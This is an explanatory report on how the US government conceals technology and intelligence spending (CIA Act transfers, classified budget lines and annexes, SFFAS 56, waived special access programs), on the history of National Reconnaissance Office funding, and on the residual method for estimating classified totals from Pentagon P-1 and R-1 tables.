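# Black budgets: how states hide technology spending and how outsiders estimate it

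## The legal and accounting devices that conceal spending

A black budget is government spending whose amount, purpose or recipient is kept out of public accounts. In the United States, it normally still begins with Congress voting for an appropriation, which is legal permission to spend a sum for a stated purpose. The secrecy comes from a few statutes, some habits of budget drafting and one accounting rule. These hide different things from different people, so an outside analyst has to know which ones apply before trusting a published number.

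### The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949

The 1949 Act gave a legal basis to a stopgap funding arrangement. *Intelligence Spending* (2007), a paper by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, traces the arrangement to January 1946, when President Truman set up a small coordinating body, the Central Intelligence Group, with no budget of its own. Its second director, Hoyt Vandenberg, paid for it from a "working fund" of allotments from the State, War and Navy Departments. The CIA replaced the group in 1947 and was funded in much the same way. Representative Carl Vinson told the House that the Act "simply legalizes" what had gone on since the agency began, and that he knew of no other way to conceal what an efficient intelligence service costs.

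Section 5 of the Act, in its current form in the U.S. Code, lets the CIA receive money from any other agency, or transfer money to one, if the White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget) approves the sum. The usual bans on moving money between appropriations do not apply, and money the CIA receives is no longer subject to the limits Congress attached to the original appropriation. In practice, the Pentagon's budget includes the CIA's money without naming it, Congress passes the defence appropriations act, and the budget office transfers the sum directly to the CIA's director. The Defense Department is not involved in that transfer, according to the Congressional Research Service. An outsider who adds up the appropriations act will therefore overestimate defence spending, even though the act's total is correct.

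Section 8 of the CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency spend money without regard to the ordinary rules on government funds. For "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" purposes, the only accounting required is a certificate from the director, which the law treats as a sufficient voucher for the amount written on it. An auditor can check an ordinary payment against a contract and an invoice, but for these payments the certificate may be the only record available.

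Congress tightened this slightly in December 2022. The director must now notify both intelligence committees, and the defence subcommittees of both appropriations committees, within 30 days of a "novel and significant" expenditure. The section defines neither word, so the director first decides which expenditures qualify. The duty also refers to the subsection that lists the agency's general spending purposes, but the certificate power is in the next subsection, so it is arguable whether the duty covers certified payments.

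A small part of the CIA's funding is public. For fiscal year 2005, for example, Congress openly authorised $239.4 million for the agency's retirement system. But the Congressional Research Service warned that even careful study of the official figures would give no valid sense of the intelligence budget's size or content.

### Line titles that give away only an amount

A line item is a single numbered entry in a budget document, with a title and an amount. The simplest way to hide what it pays for is to make it a classified line, which gives the amount under a title that doesn't describe the spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counted $89.9 billion in lines for "classified programs" in the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 budget request, or 10.6% of the $849.8 billion requested in discretionary funding.

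An analyst can still tell from such a line whether the money is for operations, procurement, or research and development, because the line sits in an account for one of these purposes. The line also appears under a military department or agency, but this is a poor guide to who uses the money, because an unspecified share is pass-through funding, which one organisation requests and another spends. Some lines instead have code words as titles, such as Link Plumeria and Retract Maple, which have appeared in the Navy's research budget for years.

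The $89.9 billion count is probably a minimum. The Congressional Research Service cautions that it may leave out classified programs that the budget documents do not identify as classified. A secret program can appear under a title that indicates secrecy or under one that looks ordinary, and the count can include only the first kind.

A budget line's title can also be vague without any classification. RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Given 48 Hours to Explain Billions in Iran War Spending* (2026) describes a Pentagon request for $67.1 billion, including $12.1 billion for classified programs and $1.2 billion for "Administration priorities". RadarOnline is a tabloid, and its figures rest on its own reading of a senators' letter and a budget office table, so they need checking. If they are right, the "Administration priorities" line is more opaque than the classified one, because a reader cannot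 tell whether its content is secret. The senators complained that the whole request was seven pages long, while requests during the Iraq and Afghanistan wars had often exceeded a hundred.

Six committees have jurisdiction over the Pentagon's classified lines: Armed Services, Appropriations and Intelligence, in each chamber.

### Classified annexes

The details left out of a public budget line usually go into a classified annex, a secret document that divides up the classified money and is attached to a public spending law or report. The two intelligence committees publish a report on each year's intelligence authorisation bill and put the dollar amounts for agencies and activities in the annex. Outsiders can read the report but see only a reference to the annex.

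Any member of Congress may read the intelligence annexes, but only in the committees' offices and under threat of sanctions for disclosure. Members can also ask the Armed Services Committees about the classified parts of defence bills. The House intelligence committee covers national intelligence and shares military intelligence with the House Armed Services Committee, while the Senate intelligence committee covers only national intelligence.

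An annex also needs a bill to attach it to. The National Security Act requires Congress to authorise intelligence spending specifically. For fiscal 2006 Congress passed no intelligence authorisation act, but a clause in the defence appropriations act deemed the money to be specifically authorised. In the Congressional Research Service's view, this met the legal requirement but gave the agencies significantly less guidance. Intelligence work had also continued for more than eight months without an authorisation act after the first President Bush refused to sign the bill in November 1990.

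### Special access programs and the waiver

A special access program is a classified program with tighter access limits than its classification level alone requires. The Secretary of Defense must report on these programs to the defence committees of Congress and must notify them before starting a new one.

The Secretary may leave information out of the reports if, in the Secretary's judgement, including it would harm national security. The Secretary must decide this case by case and give the omitted information, with the reasons for omitting it, to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defence committee. The other committee members vote on the program's funding without that information. People in the field call a program handled this way "waived". The waiver provision reads the same in the 2015 printing of the U.S. Code and in a copy checked in August 2026.

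Other sections of the U.S. Code grant the same waiver. One gives it to the Secretary for "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter form of restricted access. Another gives it to the head of the agency that builds nuclear weapons, who may also waive the requirement to report a new program and then wait before starting it.

The waiver applies only to reports. A waived program still needs an appropriation, so its money must be in some line that the full Congress passes. An analyst who estimates a total from all the lines may therefore already be counting the waived programs, but cannot tell them apart from the rest.

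### Reprogramming and balances left unspent

Budget documents record what Congress was shown before the fiscal year began. An agency can later move money from one use to another within the same appropriation, which is called reprogramming, but the published budget line keeps its old title and amount.

The main check on redirecting intelligence funds is a duty to notify Congress. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on transfer of funds between CIA and Department of Defense* bars both agencies from using transfers, reprogramming or other means to fund an activity different from the one they justified to Congress until the CIA's director or the Secretary of Defense has notified the two appropriations committees. The committees need not approve the change. Intelligence agencies can also spend money that Congress did not appropriate. For that spending, the Code's *Funding of intelligence activities* requires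 the intelligence committees to agree on procedures with the Director of National Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense.

Some appropriations remain available after the year they were made for, so an unspent balance can pay for a new activity without a new line in the current budget. CIA money for buying land stays available for three years after it is transferred to another agency, and transferred CIA construction money stays available until it is spent. The unspent balances found at the National Reconnaissance Office in the 1990s alarmed its overseers because they could be used this way. According to RadarOnline, senators were asking in September 2026 how the Pentagon would use $34 billion in unspent funds.

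Even cleared officials seem to have trouble following these movements. A commission on reforming the Pentagon's budget process recommended "classified enclaves" in which officials and Congress could share reprogramming actions and records of actual spending at every level of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service still lists building more of these enclaves as an option for Congress.

### SFFAS 56 and the published accounts

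A budget sets out what an agency plans and is permitted to spend, while its financial statements, prepared after the year closes, record what it spent, owned and owed. Since 2018, these statements have also been allowed to differ from the truth, within set rules.

In August 2016, the Defense Department was preparing for full audits of its financial statements. It told the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets accounting rules for US agencies, that following the normal rules would expose secrets. FASAB responded in 2018 with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56), which permits three things.

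1. An agency may show an amount under a different line of its statement, with no explanation, or omit a required disclosure, provided the bottom line stays the same. Suppose an agency spent $3 billion on satellites and $7 billion on everything else. It could publish $1 billion and $9 billion, and the $10 billion would still be correct.
2. An organisation may disappear from the accounts of the department it belongs to and turn up inside another's. The bottom lines of both can then change.
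3. FASAB may issue "interpretations" that allow further changes, including changes to the bottom line, and these may themselves be classified.

The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) issued its first classified interpretation, Interpretation 8, in March 2019. According to FASAB's *Classified Activities*, only people with a clearance and a need to know can read it. The public therefore cannot see the whole rule or where an agency has applied it.

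An agency also may not disclose that it has applied the standard. Every agency prints the same notice, that accounting standards allow modifications to protect classified information, whether or not it has modified anything. The board's reasoning is sound on its own terms, because a notice printed only by agencies with something to hide would expose them, and readers could see in which years it appeared. The preparers do know, and they must tell a cleared auditor whether and how they used the standard. The board had proposed specifically requiring agencies to keep records that reconcile the altered figures with the real ones, but it dropped the requirement from the final text, saying it expected agencies to keep sufficient records anyway.

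*Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs* (2018), published by the Federation of American Scientists, collects comments on the draft accounting standard. The CIA argued that protecting secrets "takes precedence over financial statements". The Pentagon's inspector general called the proposal a major shift and asked whether it would let agencies record misstated amounts to mislead readers. Kearney & Company, an accounting firm, wanted agencies to black out or classify the sensitive parts and leave the rest accurate. Most respondents generally supported the board, which answered that without the standard, agencies might have to classify their entire financial statements.

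Kearney's argument is the stronger one for anyone who has to work from the documents, because a silent substitution, unlike a redaction, doesn't show the reader that something is missing. But SFFAS 56 governs financial reports and does not change budget requests or appropriations. Estimates built from budget documents are therefore unaffected, while those built from an agency's published statements may be unreliable. The Pentagon's statements were already weak evidence. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that the department has now failed its ninth audit and talks of clean books in 2028.

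### Mandatory funds with a classified plan

In recent US defence requests, "mandatory funding" means money sought through a reconciliation law, outside the annual appropriations bills. The Senate can pass such a law by simple majority, while ordinary bills need 60 votes. The reconciliation law President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gave about $150 billion to national security. The dispute was over the breakdown of this money, since the total was public.

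The House text required a detailed spending plan within 45 days and annual spending reports after that. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled the clause non-budgetary, and Republicans removed it. The chairmen of the two armed services committees instead sent the Pentagon informal tables showing how they intended the money to be spent, and asked for a plan by 22 August 2025. The Pentagon missed the deadline, then sent the defence committees a plan for roughly $90 billion, all of it classified, and no plan for the other $60 billion.

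This account comes from a letter of 3 February 2026 to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Senate Budget Committee (2026). The letter relies on press reports for the classified plan. Ten senators on the committee signed it, nine Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. Their best point was that the law paid for barracks improvements and personnel benefits, and it is hard to see what is secret about those. Spending plans had not been wholly secret even at the height of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. The senators also saw signs that the money had paid troops during a lapse in appropriations. They asked six questions, including whether any classified programs were receiving money from the law, which had funded none by name, and requested answers by 20 February. Some coverage misreported the figures. *Congress Wants Answers From Pentagon on Classified $60 Billion Defense Budget*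 (2026) describes the $60 billion as the classified part, when that was the part with no plan at all.

The Pentagon responded by releasing an unclassified plan. In a later Senate Budget Committee statement, the committee's Democrats claimed credit for the release but did not mention any answers to the six questions. The unclassified version may leave things out, but the Pentagon was evidently able to produce one, so it had chosen to classify the whole plan.

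Mickey Addison, a retired Air Force colonel, took a calmer view in MyBaseGuide's *Budget Committee Senators Request Details on Classified DoD Budget Submittal*. He pointed out that only the committee's minority had signed the request, and that a partial plan may reflect unfinished programs or security reviews. Both points are fair, but neither explains the barracks.

The administration then expanded its use of the method, asking for $1.15 trillion in the fiscal 2027 base budget and another $350 billion through reconciliation. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, objected in April 2026 that such mandatory funding bypasses the annual process Congress uses for oversight. The Cipher Brief opinion piece that printed his statement also quotes Senator Angus King calling the reconciliation share "essentially a slush fund", a label Hegseth rejected.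 By November, Senate appropriators had proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation money into the base budget, and the House Armed Services chairman, Mike Rogers, had said a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", Newsroom America reported.

Whether legislators hear the details of spending can depend on their party. In August 2026, Pentagon leaders gave Republican senators a closed, partly classified briefing on why they needed more money through budget reconciliation, including for AI. Democrats were not invited, according to an Axios report cited in *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026).

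### The case for secrecy and the case against

Article I of the Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money". Hiding the CIA's budget inside the Pentagon's is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of that clause. But the courts have treated Congress as having the power to define what the clause requires, and lawsuits to force disclosure of even the total intelligence budget have failed, which leaves any remedy to the political process.

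Defenders of secrecy have long argued that a jump in spending from one year to the next would alert an adversary to a new program. The House intelligence committee explained this worry in 1983, saying that an enemy needs years to counter a weapon but can sometimes defeat an intelligence system just by knowing that it exists. Defenders also argue that publishing a total would lead to further disclosures, because every published figure would bring demands to explain what it included.

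Critics replied that secrecy leads to waste. Senator William Proxmire argued that government improves only under criticism, and that critics need some information. Others observed that hidden intelligence money makes the defence budget look bigger than it is, and that Soviet officials probably had a fair idea of the total anyway. Dan Glickman, then chair of the House intelligence committee, said in 1994 that without a real security reason, keeping the total secret served only to keep taxpayers uninformed.

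The defenders' second argument, that publishing the total would lead to publishing the details, has not been borne out. Congress endorsed publishing the total in 1991 and again in 1992, in provisions that still appear in the notes to the U.S. Code. The 9/11 Commission later called for publishing both the total and each agency's share. The government now publishes totals every year, but FASAB noted in 2018 that the amounts for individual agencies remained classified. The first argument holds up better because it is really about programs, whose budgets are still secret.

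Whether a few informed legislators can stand in for the public remains disputed, and the answer depends heavily on the device. A classified annex that any member may read is a reasonable substitute for a published account, at least in principle. Disclosure to two people per committee is a weaker substitute, and a certificate that the CIA's director both writes and signs is hardly one at all unless somebody asks about it. Legislators with clearance also need time to question the spending. In April 2026 the House defence appropriations subcommittee held a hearing on a $339 billion Air Force request, most of it far less secret than anything in an annex. The hearing stopped for a floor vote after 53 minutes and did not resume. By The Cipher Brief's count, seven of the 13 members present had asked their questions.

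### Device, visible trace and who is informed

| Device | What an outsider can see | Who is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers under the 1949 Act | No CIA line; the money swells the defence total | White House budget office, CIA director, intelligence committees, defence appropriators |
| Spending on the director's certificate | Nothing | CIA director; four congressional panels within 30 days if "novel and significant" |
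| Vague or coded line titles | Amount, type of account, nominal owner | Six committees with jurisdiction |
| Classified annex | The public law or report and a reference to the annex | For intelligence bills, any member, in committee offices |
| Special access program | At most an amount inside a classified or ordinary line | Defence committees |
| Waived special access program | The same | Chairman and ranking minority member of each defence committee |
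| Reprogramming and unspent balances | The original title and amount | Appropriations committees, by notice, when CIA or Pentagon intelligence money changes purpose between them |
| SFFAS 56 | A notice identical in every agency's accounts | The agency's preparers and a cleared auditor |
| Mandatory funds with a classified plan | The sum in the law; in 2026 an unclassified plan, after protest | Defence committees |

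## How the National Reconnaissance Office was paid for inside the Air Force budget

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates American spy satellites. The Pentagon and the CIA set it up on 6 September 1961, and the government did not officially acknowledge it for the next 31 years. Congress funded it every year through lines in the defence budget that concealed it. Declassified material now makes it possible to follow the money from the beginning, including two episodes in the 1990s when officials with security clearances failed to see very large sums in the office's budget.

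### Why the office itself was a secret

American satellite reconnaissance was at first only partly secret. President Eisenhower had ordered that SAMOS, the Air Force's spy satellite project, stay unclassified except for its operations, its pictures and the work on sharper cameras. *Aviation Week* reported a change in the project's management in August 1960, and the Pentagon's April 1961 telephone directory listed its office, with a subheading for satellite reconnaissance. The CIA's parallel project, Corona, was covert.

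*Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008) explains why the public half disappeared. Soviet forces had shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and President Kennedy and his advisers worried that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if Washington acknowledged them. The Pentagon stopped acknowledging SAMOS launches before the autumn of 1961. The new office was secret from its first day. It combined the Air Force and CIA projects, and took in the Navy's in spring 1962. A CIA security memo from June 1963 listed the office's name as Secret and the existence of its programme as Top Secret.

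This ruled out an ordinary classified budget line, which still shows who is asking for the money. An office whose existence is secret needs another organisation to ask on its behalf. The Air Force was the obvious choice because the NRO was formally part of it, the NRO's first director, Joseph Charyk, was also under secretary of the Air Force, and the Air Force already had the rockets and launch sites.

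### Where the money sat

The CIA had paid for the U-2 on its director's certificate under the 1949 Act, so it did not need to hide the money in another agency's budget. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001) describes how Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, wrote the first cheque himself and posted it in a plain envelope to the home of Lockheed's project manager. Fewer than 350 people knew of the aircraft before the Soviet Union shot one down.

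Satellites needed much more money, and needed it steadily, so their funding went through the annual appropriations. The defence subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees handled the sums, as they did the CIA's. Laurie, the National Reconnaissance Office's own historian, identifies the budget lines only as "non-descript line items of the defense budgets", so an analyst estimating the office's spending in the 1960s has to guess which Air Force accounts and titles to add up.

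According to The Space Review's *Red and black*, the NRO's Air Force, CIA and Navy sections each managed their own satellites but drew on one central budget. Adding the CIA's satellite spending to the NRO's total would thus count it twice. The three sections got their staff from their parent organisations, however, so some of the payroll probably never appeared in the central budget.

The office also had an understanding that Congress would approve its budget without questions as long as it stayed below $1 billion a year. The budget stayed below that limit throughout the 1960s, partly because the Air Force paid for the launch vehicles, the launch sites and the tracking and control of satellites in orbit. NASA, whose budget peaked at more than $5 billion in 1965, had to pay for most of these itself. Someone who obtained the NRO's true budget for 1965 would therefore still have underestimated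 what satellite reconnaissance cost.

### Who in Congress was told

Melvin Laird, then a Republican congressman and later defence secretary, recalled that at first only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of the office and its funding. He also remembered a White House breakfast at which President Eisenhower lectured him and Gerald Ford on the need for the programme. Eisenhower left office months before the NRO existed, so the breakfast must have concerned its predecessors. The figure of five also rests on Laird's memory alone.

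Four subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees were supposed to supervise intelligence. In the 1960s they typically met five times a year for a few hours. The full committees had fewer than thirty staff, most without clearance, and routinely kept no record of hearings. A CIA official recalled that he practically had to beg for a hearing on the agency's budget. Some legislators preferred this arrangement, including Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who said there were subjects he would rather not have information about.

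Funding for the NRO's satellites became harder to get in the 1970s, according to a classified interview that Jimmie Hill gave shortly before becoming the agency's deputy director, a post he held from 1982 to 1996. The Space Review has published an account of the interview. Hill said that until 1973 or 1974, a satellite was funded once a committee of senior Pentagon and CIA officials decided it was necessary. After that, the White House budget office and the rest of the intelligence community began to question individual projects. For fiscal 1982, the budget office cut $35 million across the board. It also tried unsuccessfully to stop the NRO from buying a second copy of one of its cheapest satellites.

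The Church Committee, the Senate's inquiry of 1975 and 1976 into intelligence abuses, also examined intelligence spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee found problems in how funds were apportioned and spent, including the transfer of Pentagon money to the CIA. It recommended that Congress authorise a national intelligence budget every year, publish the total, and have its auditors examine the agencies in full. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976 and the House followed in July 1977, which gave the NRO overseers with cleared staff.

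### How the name became public

*The New York Times* mentioned the National Reconnaissance Office in January 1971, but so briefly that nobody followed it up. A larger leak came on 12 October 1973, when a Senate committee studying government secrecy printed the name in an unclassified report. The office's internal memo *Congressional Record Item of October 12, 1973* (1973) shows that staff learned of this only after publication, when there was "no practical means of deleting it". They also found that Senator John McClellan had earlier asked the CIA's director for budget totals by organisation, and this request seems to be how the name got into the Senate's papers.

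On 9 December 1973 *The Washington Post* published the first major article on the office, headlined "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky". The National Reconnaissance Office's *Analysis of "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky"* included a statement of the programme's total funding, dated the next day. If the headline figure was an annual budget, it is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The Space Review puts the budget under $1 billion until the end of the 1960s, and Hill claimed that the budget fell in actual dollars between 1971 and 1976. All three can be right only if the budget rose sharply around 1970, or if the newspaper's sources included costs that the Air Force was paying.

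The government did not discuss the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) as openly as the press did. The NRO's *Briefing for General Penney* (1974) records that in March 1974 its staff advised a general, who was about to testify to a House subcommittee, on the advantages of being candid, going "off the record" and deferring questions. For several years the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the NRO existed if someone asked, but would say nothing else about it. The office stopped confirming this, apparently after a consultant's 1980 paper in favour of declassification drew an official's attention to the practice.

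By then it was hard to justify keeping the office's existence secret. President Carter had acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States used reconnaissance satellites, and according to documents prepared in 1979 for his CIA director, Stansfield Turner, the office's name failed "to meet the test of classification". Richard Helms, an earlier director, had feared that one harmless disclosure would lead to damaging ones. After a review panel, the Senate intelligence committee and the NRO's own director had all favoured acknowledging the office, the Pentagon did so in a one-page memorandum on 18 September 1992, but the budget stayed secret.

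### The headquarters at Westfields

The office had never had a headquarters. Its Air Force section was in Los Angeles, and the CIA and Navy sections were in different parts of the Washington area. Moreno (2015) notes in *Westfields*, an article in the NRO's own journal, that the Senate intelligence committee pressed the then director, Martin Faga, to bring them together. The NRO told the committee's chairman in September 1990 that it would do so, and in November it acquired 68 acres at Westfields, near Dulles Airport in Virginia. Rockwell International, a defence contractor, fronted for the NRO during construction, and The Virginian-Pilot found that the only sign at the main gate read "Rockwell".

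The NRO put each year's share of the cost of its headquarters into the "base" of its budget, the pool for routine running costs, reasoning that a headquarters was infrastructure. No single line in its submissions gave the whole price, so the Senate committee's staff had to work it out in an audit. They arrived at $347 million. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994) debate shows that at a briefing in November 1992 the NRO had told them of four office towers at $175 per square foot. At that rate, the finished complex of about a million square feet would have cost $175 million, about half of what the auditors found. The quoted rate may have covered only part of the work, but a single line item would have settled the question.

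President Clinton declassified the building project in August 1994, and senators denounced it the same day. Officials acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times that they had also concealed the building's cost and size from the White House (*White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*). Leon Panetta, who had just gone from White House budget director to chief of staff, did not know that the towers belonged to the government.

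House members defended the NRO. In the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency* (1994), Representative Larry Combest called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous". Senator John Warner, one of the main critics, conceded that Congress had known about the building and that its costs were in the budget submissions from 1990 onwards. That November, a joint Pentagon and CIA review concluded that the price was reasonable and that the NRO had not misled Congress, but that oversight had been inadequate and the reporting often unclear. Moreno treats this as a vindication. The Senate committee said the review confirmed its own findings that it had never been told the full cost and that the building was larger than the office needed.

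Both readings are partly right, because Congress knew there was a building but nobody could have worked out its price from the budget. The reviewers came from the two departments that ran the NRO, so their view of the price deserves some caution. Their criticism of the reporting is more persuasive because it went against their own side.

The Senate withheld $50 million until the review was finished and capped the project at $310 million. The more lasting result was a rule that any intelligence construction project above $750,000 must have its own line in the President's budget.

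### The unspent balances

Satellite programmes run for years and often slip, so the NRO carried money forward from one fiscal year to the next, a practice called forward funding. In the U.S. Senate debate on the *Intelligence Authorization Act of Fiscal Year 1996* (1995), a speaker for the intelligence committee put the normal reserve for the office's research and development accounts at up to one month's funds. The NRO had far more. Its old Air Force, CIA and Navy sections had kept separate books, hidden even from one another, and the office did not merge the accounts when it reorganised in 1992. Cancelled programmes and cautious cost estimates added to the surplus, and no one at headquarters knew the total.

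Accounts differ on when Congress found out. The Los Angeles Times (1995) traced the discovery to the questions about Westfields, while the committee said it had noticed in 1992 that balances were unusually large. If the committee's date is right, its members waited about three years to learn how much money was involved.

The estimates kept rising, to $1.7 billion in a 1995 survey and $3.7 billion in a fuller review of the records. *The New York Times* reported in January 1996 that the office had "lost track" of more than $2 billion. That wording was too strong, since Senator Bob Kerrey, the committee's vice chairman, said that no money had gone missing or been misspent. The committee complained that the money had sat idle when other agencies could have used it or the government could have reduced its debt.

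Congress took back much of the money, cutting $1.2 billion from the NRO's budget because of the balances and moving a further $820 million to peacekeeping in Bosnia. In February 1996 the CIA's director, John Deutch, and the defence secretary, William Perry, removed Jeffrey Harris, the NRO's director, and Hill, his deputy. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Deutch had told the committee's chairman days earlier that no managers would be fired, although intelligence sources said he had already decided to fire them. The new director, Keith Hall, set up a central accounting system, and by March 2013 the office could report clean audits four years in a row.

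The episode shows that appropriations can run well ahead of spending. An outsider who had managed to add up the NRO's appropriations correctly would still have overstated its spending on satellites by billions of dollars.

### Whether secrecy weakened cost control

Westfields and the balances were failures of reporting. It is harder to establish whether secrecy also made the satellites more expensive, because the office's historical budgets are still classified. Hill said that paperwork made up 2% of the cost of an NRO programme, compared with 15% for an ordinary Pentagon one, and that the White House budget office distrusted the NRO because it had no overruns. But Senator Howard Metzenbaum, who had also seen the secret figures, spoke in 1994 of "truly horrendous cost overruns".

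Corona is the standard example of secrecy working well. A small team with little outside review kept going through a series of failed launches and recovered its first film from space in August 1960, while SAMOS, which the government publicly acknowledged, was running late. But SAMOS was more difficult, because it was meant to transmit its pictures from orbit almost at once, whereas Corona dropped film back to Earth. Corona is also better evidence on speed than on cost control, because it could have nearly all the money it asked for. Laurie writes that technical feasibility, not funding, was the only limit on the satellites in the 1960s.

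The usual counter-example is the Future Imagery Architecture, a plan to replace the office's imaging satellites with a new generation. Boeing won the contract in 1999, and the government cancelled the optical satellite in 2005 after long delays and several billion dollars of spending. The contract came after the reforms of 1996, when Congress was watching the NRO more closely than ever and, by Laurie's account, other departments were copying its financial management. That timing weakens the case for blaming secrecy, even though independent engineers could not scrutinize the design or the price in public.

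Pressure to cut costs explains the failure at least as well. The House intelligence committee had declared in the mid-1990s that "ever-rising program costs can no longer be tolerated", and the Senate committee wanted smaller satellites that did more for less money. Hill had warned in 1982 that such pressure would lead his own staff to "buy in", submitting low estimates to get a programme started and revealing the real cost later. Unclassified weapons programmes fail this way too. Secrecy probably made an unrealistic price harder to challenge, but one failure is not enough to tell how much.

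In November 2000 a commission on the NRO drew nearly the opposite lesson from the 1990s and recommended a new, more secret office inside the NRO, exempt from many procurement and funding rules. Kerrey, who co-chaired the commission, had complained about over-classification during the Westfields affair but now said "we've got to get back to black". One critic called the proposal a "recipe for excessive cost growth".

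### What the released budget books still withhold

Each year the NRO sends Congress a book justifying its budget request. It refused to release any part of the book until the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, sued in 2006 and won. Most other intelligence agencies then released comparable material, but the National Security Agency did not.

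The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) redacts most of the text in the budget books it releases. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the 2010 NRO Budget Request (Redacted)* reports that 116 of 484 pages had substantial readable text and that every budget figure was missing. For fiscal 2014, the office withheld more than 90% of 534 pages, according to the federation's *Redacted Budget Book Provides a Peek at the NRO*. The public knows one recent total, $10.4 billion for fiscal 2012, only because classified budget documents leaked in 2013.

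The National Reconnaissance Office's *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Justification* (2012) still shows its structure despite the redactions, with separate chapters for optical imaging, radar imaging, signals interception from low and from high orbits, communications, launch and ground stations. In the table of contents, some page numbers remain beside blank spaces, two of them under radar imaging, so a reader can count hidden projects without learning what they are or what they cost. The launch chapter includes launch vehicles and infrastructure, which the Air Force paid for in the 1960s, so comparing the NRO's budgets from the two periods would exaggerate their growth.

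Physical details are disclosed more readily than spending. According to the fiscal 2010 book, the office sponsored more than 900 facilities and almost 3,000 computer networks. Its government staff numbered only about 975, all on loan from other organisations such as the Air Force, the Navy and the CIA. An analyst who estimated the NRO's budget from its headcount would miss nearly all of it, because contractors do most of the work.

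The fiscal 2013 book also has a section headed "Appropriations Use", which would presumably show which appropriations the money comes from. Everything under the heading was redacted, so this information was still secret half a century after the NRO began.

### Pass-through funding and the attempts to end it

The general arrangement is now public. The Air Force's budget still includes pass-through funding, which came to $45.1 billion for the Air Force and Space Force together in the fiscal 2025 request. The Congressional Research Service does not give the NRO's share, but it lists the NRO among the defence agencies with their own accounts for classified money. The office may therefore no longer depend on the Air Force for all its funding.

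Critics today complain less about secrecy than about fairness between the services. Pass-through money makes the Air Force look better funded than it is, which may mislead legislators who compare the services' shares of the defence budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fix this in its defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2019. Section 1002 would have required the Pentagon, starting with its fiscal 2020 request, to move the pass-through money from the Air Force's accounts to defence-wide accounts, which belong to no single service.

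The Trump administration replied that the shift needed "further study" of its implications for national security, and promised to work with the committee. The House bill had no equivalent provision, and the final law left the provision out. House members tried again with the Air Force Budget Transparency Act of 2020, the Defense Budget Transparency Act of 2022 and two amendments drafted for the fiscal 2023 defence bill. In March 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed the move as an option for Congress, along with making no change.

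The administration never publicly explained its security objection, which cannot have rested on the total alone because the Air Force publishes that figure. But moving the money could reveal which budget lines had contained it. If $5 billion left the Air Force's accounts in one year, analysts could identify the lines that shrank by that amount and look for the same lines in older budgets. Spreading the transfer over several years, or merging lines at the same time, would make those lines harder to identify, so the risk looks manageable.

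Inertia may explain more of why the arrangement persists. The Congressional Research Service reports doubts about whether the armed services have the ability or the incentive to propose changes themselves. The intelligence agencies also have little reason to press for change, since they already get their money this way.

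## Estimating classified totals from United States budget documents

With each annual budget request, the Pentagon publishes the P-1, a table of the equipment it wants to buy, and the R-1, a table of its research and development projects. Both include classified money, so an outsider can use these public documents alone to estimate how much American weapons and research spending is secret. The usual approach, called the residual method, is to subtract every listed item from a published total and treat the remainder as hidden.

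### How to do the calculation

An estimate takes five steps.

1. Get the P-1 and R-1 from the same budget. Choose between requested, approved and actual amounts, and use the same kind for every line.
2. Add up the lines titled "Classified Programs".
3. Add the lines with code names, and those with titles too vague to reveal a purpose.
4. In each account, subtract all the printed lines from the account's published total. Any remainder is money with no line of its own, so add that too.
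5. Compare the result with the published totals for intelligence spending.

The subtraction is easiest to see in a small account. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025), lists the Army's applied research for fiscal 2025. The 19 lines that describe a project add up to $1,085.6 million, while the published total is $1,121.4 million. The difference, $35.8 million, is exactly the amount on a line numbered 999 and titled "Classified Programs", so an analyst would have found the right figure even if the Army had left that line out.

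The example also shows that a gap in the line numbers need not mean a secret project was removed. The ordinary line numbers skip from 27 to 29, but the printed lines add up to the whole total, so no money is missing.

The tables show roughly how far a secret project has advanced, because each stage of research has its own classified line. The Army requested $511.5 million for classified research in fiscal 2027, including $261.5 million for developing components and prototypes.

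The P-1 and R-1 leave out pay and operating costs, which matter a great deal for intelligence agencies. Classified research came to about $35 billion in fiscal 2025, about two-fifths of the $89.9 billion in classified lines that the Congressional Research Service counted in that year's request. The rest was for procurement and operations. An estimate built from the two tables should therefore be called an estimate of classified acquisition, meaning procurement and research, not of the black budget.

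### The fiscal 2010 study

Harrison (2009), of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an independent research institute, applied the method to 24 years of budgets in *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request*. For fiscal 2010, he found $18.1 billion in classified procurement and $17.7 billion in classified research. The total, $35.8 billion, was 17% of the Pentagon's acquisition request. The Air Force's budget held $29.0 billion of it, partly because other agencies' money passed through it.

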